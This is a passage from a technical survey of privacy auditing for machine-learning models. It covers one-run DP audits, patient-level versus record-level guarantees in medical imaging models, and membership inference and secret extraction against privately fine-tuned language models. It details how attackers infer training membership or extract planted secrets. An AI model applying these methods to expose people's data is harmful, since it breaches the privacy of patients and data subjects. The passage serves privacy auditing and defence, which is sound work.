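The memberships must come from independent fair coin tosses hidden from the decoder. Du and colleagues trained on exactly half of the pool, so someone who knew all the other memberships could work out the last one by counting, without looking at the model. Tossing a separate coin for each record, or choosing one record at random from each of many pairs, would solve this. The decoder may train any number of shadow models, provided that their training sets depend on the coins only through the target model's output.

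The auditor must also fix the number of guesses, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing anchors in advance, or tune them on a separate model. Choosing a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 0.1% requires knowing which records were non-members. The auditor can use that knowledge to compare attacks, but not to certify a bound.

Finally, the statistical method has to allow for guesses that depend on one another. Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent guesses, and joint decoding makes the problem worse because one wrong anchor can cause many wrong guesses. Agrawal and colleagues' method is also unsuitable as it stands, because it relies on each score being a sum of many small independent contributions.

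In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang and colleagues state a theorem that would give joint decoders a tighter bound than the one by Steinke and colleagues. It compares any private algorithm and any decoder with a set of independent channels, one per canary, that have the same f-DP curve. According to the theorem, the real audit is never more likely than the independent channels to produce a given low number of errors. This fails for a simple algorithm that publishes nothing in 95% of runs and, in the other 5%, reveals the memberships of 20 canaries chosen at random from 100,000. Changing one canary's membership affects the output with probability 5% × 20/100,000, or 10⁻⁵, so the algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who makes 20 guesses will get them all right in at least 5% of runs. With independent channels, the probability of 20 correct guesses would be about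 three in a million.

The theorem therefore can't hold as stated. The tight results based on it are still credible when the errors are close to independent, as when each canary has its own coordinate. But joint decoding is useful only when canaries overlap, and in that case the auditor can't rely on the theorem. The bound by Steinke and colleagues, with its extra allowance for δ, remains valid.

A rough calculation from the DP-SGD results at ε = 4 suggests that an auditor might gain a little by using the cascade instead of LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA flagged about 35 members and 25 non-members, and the cascade flagged about 45 members and 25 non-members. If the experiment had met all the conditions, and ignoring δ, LiRA's 35 correct guesses out of 60 would not have supported any ε above zero at 95% confidence. The cascade's 45 out of 70 would have supported an ε of about 0.15, still far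 below the stated budget of 4.

An auditor who designs the canaries can often prevent this interference. If record 2 in the example contributed (0, 1), it would have no effect on the first coordinate, and the single-record attacker would reach 95% without joint decoding. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) applies this idea to realistic canaries with a method called IBIS, which adjusts the canaries so that each is easy to detect and has little effect on the others' scores. IBIS reduces overlap by making the model's internal representations of the canaries closer to perpendicular. It updates one model as the canaries change instead of retraining, and it improved detection while using up to 100 times less computation than earlier ways to design canaries.

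Joint decoding is more useful when nobody can choose the records. The photographs or patient records in a real training set overlap in uncontrolled ways, so an attacker who scores them one at a time may underestimate how much the model reveals about them.

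## Auditing medical models when patients contribute several records

A hospital patient may have a dozen chest X-rays on file. When the hospital trains a model on its archive, it usually includes either all of a patient's X-rays or none. The attacker in the last section had to infer membership separately for each record. Here the attacker wants to know only whether one person was in the training data, and each of that person's k records gives evidence.

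### What a record-level budget promises a patient

Most trainers state their privacy budget, ε, per record. When δ is zero, group privacy gives a patient with k records a guarantee of kε. Removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all k, one at a time, changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

When δ is not zero, it grows much faster than ε. Every removal contributes another δ, multiplied by the factors of e^ε from the removals before it. The patient's guarantee is then kε with a new δ of

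δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

*Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) gives a general method of keeping at most k records per person, running any record-level private algorithm, and deriving the per-person guarantee.

Suppose a patient has four records and the budget per record is an ε of 2 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The formula gives the patient an ε of 8, but at a δ of about 0.005, nearly 500 times larger. At the original δ, the patient's ε can exceed 8. For example, with Gaussian noise, an ε of 2 corresponds to a separation of 0.5. If all four records push the output the same way, their combined separation is 2, which corresponds to an ε of 10.

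A per-record privacy guarantee implies no useful guarantee for a patient who contributes many records. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a privacy budget of ε = 1.99 per image and up to 124 images per patient. For a patient with 124 images, group privacy gives an ε of about 247. If δ were 10⁻⁵ per image, the patient's δ would pass 1 at the seventh image, and the guarantee would then no longer limit what the model could leak about the patient.

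The general formula often overestimates ε for DP-SGD, which samples each record into a batch independently. At a sampling rate of 1%, only about 0.4% of batches contain two or more records from a patient who contributed ten. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) uses the distribution of the number of a patient's records in a batch to calculate a smaller ε for the same training run.

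### How evidence from several records adds up

Group privacy bounds the worst case. An attacker's actual gain depends on how the records' effects combine. Suppose each record has a separation of 0.5 and the patient has either one record or 16.

| Evidence | Separation | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 16 records with independent signals | 2 | 84% | 14% |
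| 16 records with fully aligned effects | 8 | 99.997% | Almost 100% |

In the middle row, each record leaves its own trace with its own noise, and the attacker adds up the 16 scores. The separations combine as they do across separate training steps, giving √(16 × 0.5²) = 2. In the bottom row, all 16 records shift the same noisy quantity, so the noise is counted only once and the separations add up directly, giving 16 × 0.5 = 8.

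Real records can also add less than independent ones would. A model that has learned from 15 nearly identical scans may hardly change when it trains on a sixteenth, and 16 measurements of the same small shift with the same noise give no more information than one.

The attacker also has to combine the scores well. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) multiplies the membership probabilities of a user's records, under the simplifying assumption that they are independent. If the records share their noise, this counts the same evidence several times. An attacker who uses only the highest of the 16 scores avoids this repeated counting but discards useful evidence. With independent signals, that attacker is at most 68% accurate, compared with 84% for one who adds the scores.

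### An audit of seven medical datasets

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to individual patients in seven collections of clinical data.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 3.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 5.8 |
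| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | 18.5 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | 2.1 |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | 1.2 |
| FairVision | Retinal images | 28,542 | 28,542 | 1 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown | Unknown |

The team trained 200 diagnostic models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients. The models in the main audit had about 1.5 million parameters and were trained without DP, but with steps to prevent overfitting. The attack was a likelihood-ratio test from the same family as LiRA.

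They then looked at one record at a time. About 100 of the models had trained on the record and 100 had not, so they could compare the two sets of rescaled confidences. If these have means m₁ and m₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, and both follow bell curves, the attack's success on that record is

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)).

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about that record than a model trained without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

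The team scored each patient by the highest AUC among that patient's records, reasoning that an attacker who identifies one record has identified the patient. This score can understate the risk. In the example with 16 independent signals, every record has an AUC of 0.64, so the patient's score would also be 0.64, but an attacker who added up the evidence would reach 0.92. The score does reflect aligned effects, because each model was trained on all of a patient's records or none. When the team first sampled by record, they underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

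Taking a maximum can also overstate the risk, since it tends to pick records whose AUC was overestimated by chance. With 100 models on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04. If the errors were independent, the maximum for a patient with 18 records that leak nothing would average about 0.57, so this bias can't explain scores close to 1.

### What the averages hid

On average across all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, some of whom the attack could identify almost perfectly. As Carlini and colleagues had pointed out, an average can hide a few people whom an attack reliably identifies.

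Knolle and colleagues report that even the aggregate TPR at an FPR of 0.01% did not reveal the problem, so the usual advice to report the TPR at a low FPR may not be enough. An aggregate test usually attacks a single model and applies one threshold to all records, so it can't show whether the same patient would be identifiable across many models.

The patient scores are also averages over many models, so a particular released model could expose a patient more or less than their score suggests. The scores don't certify a lower bound on ε either.

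Larger models put more patients at risk. On the skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share was one in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type, one in 1,000 with a vision transformer (a bigger and more recent design), and one in ten with the same transformer working on larger images. The first increase amounts to one or two photographs. The last is much larger, but it came from doubling the width and height of the images, so resolution probably matters as well as the number of parameters. This dataset has no patient identifiers, so the team treated every photograph as a separate patient, and the study's most dramatic figures therefore describe the risk to individual records. The trend on CheXpert was similar, with lower attack success overall.

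### Who was most exposed

The team compared the make-up of the 1% of records with the highest AUCs to that of the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common among these most vulnerable records than expected. Records from Black patients were 31% more common, and those from patients with cancer were 18% more common.

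The differences were larger for mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts more than eight times as often. The models were trained to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings as labels. Most of the overrepresented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset's records, which fits the idea that a model has to memorise unusual cases to do well on them. But the correlation between group size and exposure was weak to moderate, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation.

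### How realistic the attack is

An attacker needs access to the model, some data about the target patient, and reference models. To show that such an attack is practical, Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model that others had already trained on Spanish X-rays. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65.

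In this test, the members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model trained at one hospital may be more confident about all of that hospital's X-rays, including those it never saw. Some of the attack's success could therefore come from recognising the hospital rather than the patient. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that a real attacker would face it too.

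The attacker may not need the complete record. When the attacker had only basic information such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or only one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram, the attack was weaker overall but still worked well on some patients. In the Technical University of Munich's press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle describes a hypothetical patient who recovered from cancer years ago. An insurer learns that the patient's data helped train a tumour model and raises the premium without the patient ever finding out why.

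*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predictions on that patient's future records, including some made after the patient's health had changed. This suggests that attackers might also be able to use a record outside the training set to infer that the patient's other records were in it. The shift can do harm even without an attack, because a model that relies on features that identify the patient instead of the disease may repeat an old diagnosis.

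### What record-level DP did for patients

The team trained further sets of models on PTB-XL and EMBED with DP, at several privacy budgets, all stated per record. Patients' scores fell as the budget shrank. At most budgets, no patient's score exceeded the highest AUC that the record-level guarantee allows, but at ε = 1 some patients' scores did.

Knolle and colleagues regard this as expected, because the guarantee covers one record and many patients had several. They conclude that protecting everyone fully requires DP at the patient level. The theory supports them, but the measured excess is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the apparent violations could be sampling error. With Gaussian noise, an ε of 1 at the δ they used for EMBED limits the AUC to about 0.57. A patient with 18 records would reach roughly that value by luck alone when only the highest estimate counts.

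### When the related records belong to other people

Patients' records can also resemble those of other patients, for example because they attended the same hospital. Humphries and colleagues, in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, show what this does to the usual reading of ε. They first prove that, if members and non-members are independent draws from one population,

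TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the limit is 0.46. In a second version of the game, the trainer picks one of several hospitals at random and trains on its patients, and the non-members come from the other hospitals. Each training record then carries information about the rest. Removing one record limits that record's effect but leaves thousands of similar records in place. In the extreme case where all n records from a hospital are identical, the proof has to apply DP n times, and the limit on the ratio of probabilities becomes e^(nε).

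Ordinary attacks benefited from these relationships even though they weren't designed to use them. When the team split census records into two clusters and trained on one, the attacks were nearly perfect for ε of 1 or more. A model trained only on women's records at ε = 0.01 was about as vulnerable as one trained without privacy on equal numbers of women and men. Natural differences between four hospitals' heart disease data also helped the attacks, but training on data from one Texas health region had a smaller effect.

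The researchers stress that none of this breaks DP. The attacker learns which kind of record the model was trained on, then guesses that a woman's record was probably a member. The attacker would make the same guess about a woman who had refused to take part. DP limits the effect of a woman's own participation, which is small in this case. It is therefore wrong to treat ε as a cap on the success of every membership guess, regardless of what the guess is based on.

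Leaving the study would remove all of a patient's repeated scans, so a guarantee stated per patient covers the full effect of that decision. It doesn't cover what other people's records reveal about the patient, which would require treating the whole dataset as the unit of privacy.

### What counts as a member

A membership inference attack on one scan can give a misleading answer if the training data contain a nearly identical scan. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this effect with news articles, which often appear on several websites in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and set the attack's threshold on articles with no near-duplicates in the training data, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. When an article was absent from the training data but a near-duplicate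 was present, the attack flagged the article as a member 99.7% of the time.

Removing duplicates didn't solve the problem. After the team deleted articles with similarity above 0.8 and retrained, the remaining articles with similarity between 0.7 and 0.8 still caused false alarms about 99% of the time, despite a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

They also tested whether an attacker who knows that the near-duplicates were in the data can tell if the exact record was there too. For a language model, the attacker often could, with an AUC of 0.75. For an image classifier, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the model had already learned from the near-duplicates almost everything it could learn from the exact picture. The presence of the near-duplicates as a group was still detectable, with an AUC of 0.69. Similarly, a diagnostic model trained on three mammograms of the same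 breast may reveal very little about whether a fourth was included. A record-level audit would then find low leakage even though the patient remained identifiable.

Hospital databases also hold several records per patient, spread over linked tables of visits, prescriptions and test results. In *Finding Connections* (2026), Ward, Wang and Cheng study synthetic databases, which a generator produces to imitate a real one. They define a member as the full set of linked rows belonging to one user. If these sets don't overlap, and each is either entirely in the training data or entirely absent, then finding that any one row was in the training data shows that the user is a member.

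The attack trains a neural network on the synthetic database to summarise each user's rows and the links between them, then checks how close a real user's summary is to a synthetic one. When a generator called RelDiff was trained on 1,000 users from Californian census data, the attack identified about 150 of them without any false alarms, while the best single-table attack identified none. For a generator called ClavaDDPM, trained on airline customer data, the new attack identified 17% of users without false alarms, compared with 7% for the single-table attack.

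The new attack had no advantage on RelDiff's airline data or on any database from a third generator, which reproduced the links between tables poorly. Its average performance was often slightly worse than that of the simpler attacks. Ward and colleagues leave generators with user-level DP to future work, so their figures show how much linked rows can leak but not how well DP would protect them.

### Protecting patients instead of records

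Patient-level DP keeps the usual definition but changes which datasets count as neighbours. In *P3SGD* (2019), an early version for pathology images, two datasets are neighbours if one contains all the images of one additional patient. The ε then applies to the patient, however many images that patient has.

A patient-level guarantee requires changes to DP-SGD. At each step, the trainer draws patients at random instead of records, averages the gradients of each patient's records, clips that average to length C, and adds noise. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that this usually gives more useful models than training per record and converting the guarantee with group privacy. The trainer can also cap the number of records per patient and account for the cap. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends allowing more than one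 record per patient, because the extra records make the training data larger and more varied. It also notes that some software supports only record-level DP. A hospital that has already trained per record would need a new training run to sample and clip by patient, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out.

Patient-level training lowers accuracy because it sums fewer gradients at each step. For the mammograms, at a sampling rate of 1%, record-level training sums about 3,600 clipped gradients per step, while patient-level training sums about 194, clipped to the same maximum length. Both need the same amount of noise for the same ε, so relative to the largest possible signal, the noise is more than 18 times greater in patient-level training. Averaging over a patient's images makes each gradient more reliable, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

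Few studies have directly measured how much diagnostic performance medical models lose when differential privacy hides all of a patient's records. *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (2023) measured the loss under a much stricter guarantee, which hides the entire contribution of one of 20 participating institutions. The AUC for diagnosing bleeding in the brain fell from 0.91 without privacy to 0.70 with a standard method at the lowest noise level tested, and an improved method raised it to 0.82. Hiding one patient among thousands should reduce performance much less than hiding a twentieth of the data, so these figures are best read as a pessimistic limit.

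Many researchers still protect single images. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) and *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) state that their guarantees hold per radiograph, not per patient. But *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) protects a patient's entire table of hospital records, so patient-level protection is feasible for at least some medical data.

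According to the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, the noise that differential privacy adds may reduce accuracy most for underrepresented groups. These are often the same patients whom Knolle and colleagues found most exposed without it. A hospital that weighs the two risks needs to measure accuracy and attack success for each group, since an average would hide differences between groups.

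To test a patient-level budget, an auditor must toss one coin per patient and include or exclude all of that patient's records together. The resulting empirical epsilon should be compared with the patient-level budget. If the trainer has only promised an ε of 1 per record, a bound of 3 for a patient with ten records does not indicate an error in the proof or the code.

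## Language models fine-tuned with differential privacy

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain the model on a huge, mostly public collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller collection that may be private, such as a company's emails. If they use DP only for fine-tuning, the stated privacy budget covers only the smaller collection. That budget usually limits what the model can leak about a single piece of text, rather than about all the text from one person.

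Reported attacks on language models fine-tuned at a stated ε of 8 range from no better than chance to nearly perfect. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the attacker had, what they looked for and how the model was trained.

### A benchmark of private fine-tuning

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared four ways of fine-tuning with DP-SGD. Most of their results are for Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model. Its pretraining data, the Pile, is public, so they could check how the private text related to it.

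- Full fine-tuning changes all one billion parameters.
- Head fine-tuning changes only the last layer, about 100 million parameters.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, about a million parameters in all.
- Prefix tuning, a trainable form of prompting, also freezes the model. It learns the internal equivalent of 64 extra tokens placed before every input, which takes about 130 million parameters.

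The private text came from the Pile's sources (books, GitHub code and Enron emails) or from elsewhere (chat dialogues with summaries, and German Wikipedia). The privacy budget applied to individual chunks of 256 tokens.

The main attack was RMIA with a single reference model. In the stronger version, the attacker had a second copy of Pythia 1B, fine-tuned the same way on a different part of the same private dataset. In the weaker version, the attacker had only the public pretrained model. The table gives the AUC, averaged over datasets and fine-tuning methods.

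| Attacker's reference model | Source of private text | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on similar data | Elsewhere | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned on similar data | Same as the Pile | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Public pretrained model | Elsewhere | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Public pretrained model | Same as the Pile | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that the private text's closeness to the pretraining data raises the risk, even if the model never saw that text in pretraining. For books at ε = 8, the stronger attack had an AUC of 0.77 on text held out of pretraining and 0.76 on text included in it.

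The averages support this, but not every method follows the pattern. With the stronger attack at ε = 8, moving from outside text to the Pile's sources raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.90 for prefix tuning and from 0.64 to 0.71 for LoRA, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.70 for head fine-tuning. Only two datasets came from outside the Pile, so other differences between the texts could also matter. In the benchmark's tests on a slightly larger model, Pythia 1.4B, the gap almost vanished, with averages of 0.89 and 0.91.

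LoRA usually leaked less than full fine-tuning. Among models that predicted held-out GitHub code equally well, the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger gap for GPT-2, an older and smaller model, after ordinary fine-tuning on news articles. Its attack detected 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA.

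The results at ε = 0.1 cast doubt on the stronger attack's scores. With a negligible δ and randomly chosen members, DP limits the average AUC at this ε to e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1), or 0.525. The averages of 0.61 and 0.64 are above this limit, and full fine-tuning on GitHub code reached 0.80. Some scores rose when ε fell from 8 to 0.1. Something besides the influence of single chunks was probably helping the attacker, who knew how the experimenters had split the data. For example, if chunks from one document tended to land on the same side of the split, the attacker could recognise the document, and the guarantee for single chunks wouldn't limit that. An error in the training code could also explain the high scores.

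The weaker attack's scores at ε = 0.1 stay within the limit, so they are better evidence that closeness matters. At ε = 8, however, the difference is only 0.51 against 0.55. Marek and colleagues recommend budgets of about 0.1 or less for practical protection, but this recommendation depends heavily on the stronger attack.

They also planted canaries by adding ten unusual tokens to the start of 1% of the records. After training, they ranked each planted prefix against 256 alternatives by its probability under the model. Exposure is log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(prefix's rank), so it rises by one each time the rank halves. A prefix the model hasn't memorised scores 1.44 on average, and the measured exposure at ε = 0.1 was close to that. Prefix tuning was the most vulnerable method in this test, while LoRA and head fine-tuning were resistant with or without DP.

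Private fine-tuning did little to protect the pretraining data, which the privacy budget doesn't cover. After fine-tuning, Pythia 1B could usually still reproduce more than 460 of 505 Pile passages that a larger Pythia model is known to have memorised. Prefix tuning at ε = 0.1 lowered the number to about 430.

### The same budget with different training settings

The benchmark compared fine-tuning methods. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the method, model and data fixed and varied only the training hyperparameters (batch size, number of training steps and learning rate), adjusting the noise each time to give the same stated ε. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained one.

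They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 33,000 Enron emails and the larger Llama 2 on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles. They measured how readily the models revealed secrets instead of testing for membership. For the emails, the secrets were strings such as names with phone numbers, and the score was the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt they could find that made the model produce it. For the profiles, they asked the model which genre an author writes in and counted how often the answer contained the right one.

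On a version of TOFU with three paraphrases added for each record, some Llama 2 models at ε = 8 revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed little about them. The pretrained model, which had not been trained on the profiles, scored 13.5%. Changing the random seed affected the scores much less than changing the hyperparameters.

Hu and colleagues estimated the effect of each setting by regressing the scores on its logarithm. If the logarithms are natural ones, the coefficients imply these average changes when one setting doubles and the other two stay the same:

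| Setting doubled | Email score, GPT-2 small at ε = 4 | Genres revealed, Llama 2 7B at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | +0.35 | +4.7 percentage points |
| Training steps | +0.26 | +3.3 percentage points |
| Batch size | +0.09 | +2.0 percentage points |

All three effects were statistically significant, but the regressions are only a rough guide because the true relationships may not be linear. For a fixed total number of examples processed, using larger batches and fewer steps reduced memorisation. The usual advice for improving accuracy under DP is to increase the batch size, the number of steps and, with large batches, the learning rate. Following it may produce a more accurate model that also memorises more at the same ε.

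### Why this does not contradict DP

The stated ε is an upper limit on leakage, so two algorithms with the same ε can leak different amounts. For example, the learning rate doesn't enter the calculation of ε for DP-SGD, because an attacker who sees every update can divide it out. An attacker who sees only the finished model can't do this, so the learning rate may change what they can infer without changing ε.

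The noise calculation accounts for the number of steps, but the extra noise may not fully offset the effect of more steps on the final model. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulated examples, with 180,000 records, batches of 4,096 and ε = 4, increasing the steps from 150 to 2,000 raised the required noise multiplier from 0.80 to 1.43. If a record pushed the model in the same direction every time it entered a batch, and the final model were the sum of these pushes and the noise, the separation for that record would rise from about 0.35 to 0.71. This simple calculation also wrongly predicts that larger batches and fewer steps would increase memorisation, so it can explain only part of the pattern.

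Algorithms with the same stated ε and δ can also have different privacy curves. In another simulation, the curves for 150, 500 and 2,000 steps met at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶ but differed elsewhere. With more steps, ε was lower at smaller values of δ and higher at larger ones.

DP limited the effect of any one email, but the memorisation scores were for secrets repeated across emails, with each of the 13 email secrets appearing in between 24 and 925 of them. Under group privacy, a stated budget of ε = 8 therefore gave even the rarest secret a guarantee of only ε = 192, with a much larger δ. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and argue that it matters less for their purpose, because they were studying the variation between models, not whether a given ε protects the secrets.

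They also tested whether the models that memorised more had a higher empirical epsilon. Using the canaries described below, they audited GPT-2 small with seven combinations of settings. The empirical epsilon varied, but at a stated budget of 8 it had almost no rank correlation with the memorisation score (−0.13). Its correlation with the loss on held-out text was stronger (−0.71), so models that had learned the task better tended to have a higher empirical epsilon. When the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.003, memorisation increased but the empirical epsilon fell. With only seven combinations, the correlations are imprecise, and the audit may have been too weak to track the true epsilon. Even so, someone who chose the model with the lowest empirical epsilon could have chosen one that reveals more secrets.

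### Canaries that language models remember

To audit language models, developers have often used strings of random tokens, which turn out to be poor canaries. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, built better ones from a prefix followed by a secret, usually a single token. They compared five ways of choosing the secret:

- a random token;
- one of the rarest tokens in the training data;
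- a token that rarely follows the one before it;
- the token that the model itself considers least likely;
- a new token, added to the vocabulary and used only in canaries.

New tokens work well because a language model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training on ordinary text barely changes a new token's embedding, so the canaries' effect on it is easy to see. The auditor can delete or reset the embedding after the audit. The audit remains valid because an auditor may choose the starting weights. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) had used a similar idea to audit Gemma 2, a Google model, but with existing tokens that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

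Without DP, new tokens raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 4.2% to 49.6% on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. For private training, Panda and colleagues used Steinke and colleagues' one-run audit. They generated 1,000 canaries, trained on a random half, and made 100 guesses about membership using only the finished model's loss. The stated budget was an epsilon of 4. The table gives the empirical epsilon for GPT-2 small, averaged over two datasets and two fine-tuning methods.

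| Secret | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New token | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Unlikely pair of tokens | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Rare token | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Token the model considers least likely | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Random token | 0.09 | 0.00 |

An auditor using random tokens would have found almost no leakage from the same training procedure. New tokens weren't always best. With full fine-tuning on PersonaChat, a set of conversations, they supported an ε of only 0.84 at 95% confidence, while unlikely pairs supported 1.29. With 100 guesses, the audit could not have certified an ε above 2.99 at 99% confidence.

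The training setup affected the audit results as much as the secret did. The main audits ran for 1,000 steps and included each canary in a batch with 10% probability, so the model trained on each one about 100 times. With ten steps, about one pass over the canaries, the bound was zero at the same stated budget. It was also zero when the model trained on the whole canary and the attacker used the loss on all of it, because the prefix added noise to the score. Random prefixes worked better than ordinary text, probably because the model didn't also have to learn a natural continuation for them.

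Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, argue that a canary can also be too unusual, because LoRA may not have enough capacity to learn text that is very far from normal. They ask a language model to write canaries in the style of the private data, but with a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common while keeping the text mostly coherent. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 on Enron emails with LoRA, mostly without DP, these canaries gave stronger attacks than earlier designs. The best temperature increased with the size of the LoRA matrices. It was also lower for reconstruction attacks than for membership inference, so a canary designed for one may work poorly for the other.

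### Repeating a secret up to 50 times

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used more realistic canaries. They took email addresses and phone numbers from a dataset of personal information and planted each in the fine-tuning data between one and 50 times. They then gave the model the text that came before the address or number and counted an extraction if the model's answer contained it. They also ran a membership inference attack called Window-Based Comparison, which looks for local signs of memorisation in the text.

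The study tested four models with one to two billion parameters, all fine-tuned with LoRA. Its broader audit used stated privacy budgets of 3, 5 and 8, and canaries with 1, 10 and 50 copies.

| Model | Secrets extracted without DP (1, 10, 50 copies) | AUC without DP | AUC at ε = 3, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.3%, 69%, 94% | 0.66 | 0.493, 0.495, 0.491 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7%, 94%, 98% | 0.98 | 0.494, 0.494, 0.494 |
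| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, 94%, 97% | 0.97 | 0.489, 0.489, 0.489 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 4%, 96%, 98% | 0.98 | 0.502, 0.502, 0.504 |

They extracted no secret from any model fine-tuned with DP at any of the three privacy budgets, even with 50 copies. Google had pretrained VaultGemma with DP, but this didn't protect the secrets used in fine-tuning without DP, as the last row shows.

In a separate experiment at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues matched the training settings to find out whether clipping or noise was responsible. With clipping alone, they still extracted all the secrets that had 50 copies from LLaMA and Gemma 2, 83% of them from Gemma 3 and 45% from VaultGemma. When they added noise, they extracted none in 9,600 attempts, and still none when they sampled ten answers for each secret.

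For 50 copies at ε = 5 per record, group privacy guarantees only ε = 250, which is too weak to explain the protection. Some models had also learned much less overall. On a task with three possible answers, LLaMA's accuracy in the matched experiment was 81% with clipping alone and 47% with noise, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. Gemma 2 is more convincing evidence that noise can prevent extraction without ruining the model. In the broader audit at ε = 5, it was 79% accurate on the same task and returned exactly the right personal information for 86% of test examples, but revealed no canaries.

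Each model's fine-tuning data contained only 80 canaries repeated 50 times. None were extracted, but the true extraction rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence, treating the canaries as independent. Stronger prompts might also have worked better. The near-chance AUCs do not rule out a weak membership signal either. In the matched experiment, LLaMA's AUC at ε = 5 was 0.453, more than three standard errors below 0.5 for the 800 members and 1,000 non-members. The two groups may therefore have differed slightly before training, which could hide such a signal. Each AUC also covers canaries with different numbers of copies, so it could miss a signal limited to the most repeated ones.

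In the models trained without noise, the Window-Based Comparison score barely distinguished the member secrets that could be extracted from those that could not, with an AUC of 0.54. The loss did somewhat better, at 0.69. A near-chance membership test therefore can't replace an extraction test, nor can an extraction test replace a membership test.

### Reconciling the results

The table summarises the main results from private training.

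| Study | What the attacker looked for | Stated ε | Result | Certifies a lower bound on ε? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | Chunks of ordinary text | 8 | Average AUC of 0.51 to 0.78 | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Facts found in several records | 8 | Models revealed from few to over 80% of them | No |
| Panda and colleagues | Canaries with new tokens | 4 | Empirical epsilon of 0.74 to 1.24 | Yes, at 95% confidence |
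| Noor and colleagues | Emails and phone numbers, 1 to 50 copies | 3, 5 and 8 | AUC of 0.49 to 0.50, no extraction | No |

The results of the benchmark and the November 2026 audit are closer than their headline figures suggest. At ε = 8, the benchmark's attacker with only the public pretrained model had an average AUC of 0.51 on outside text, close to the 0.49 to 0.50 in the later audit. The benchmark's high scores came from an attacker with a second model fine-tuned on similar private data. A competitor with comparable data might have such a model, but an ordinary user wouldn't.

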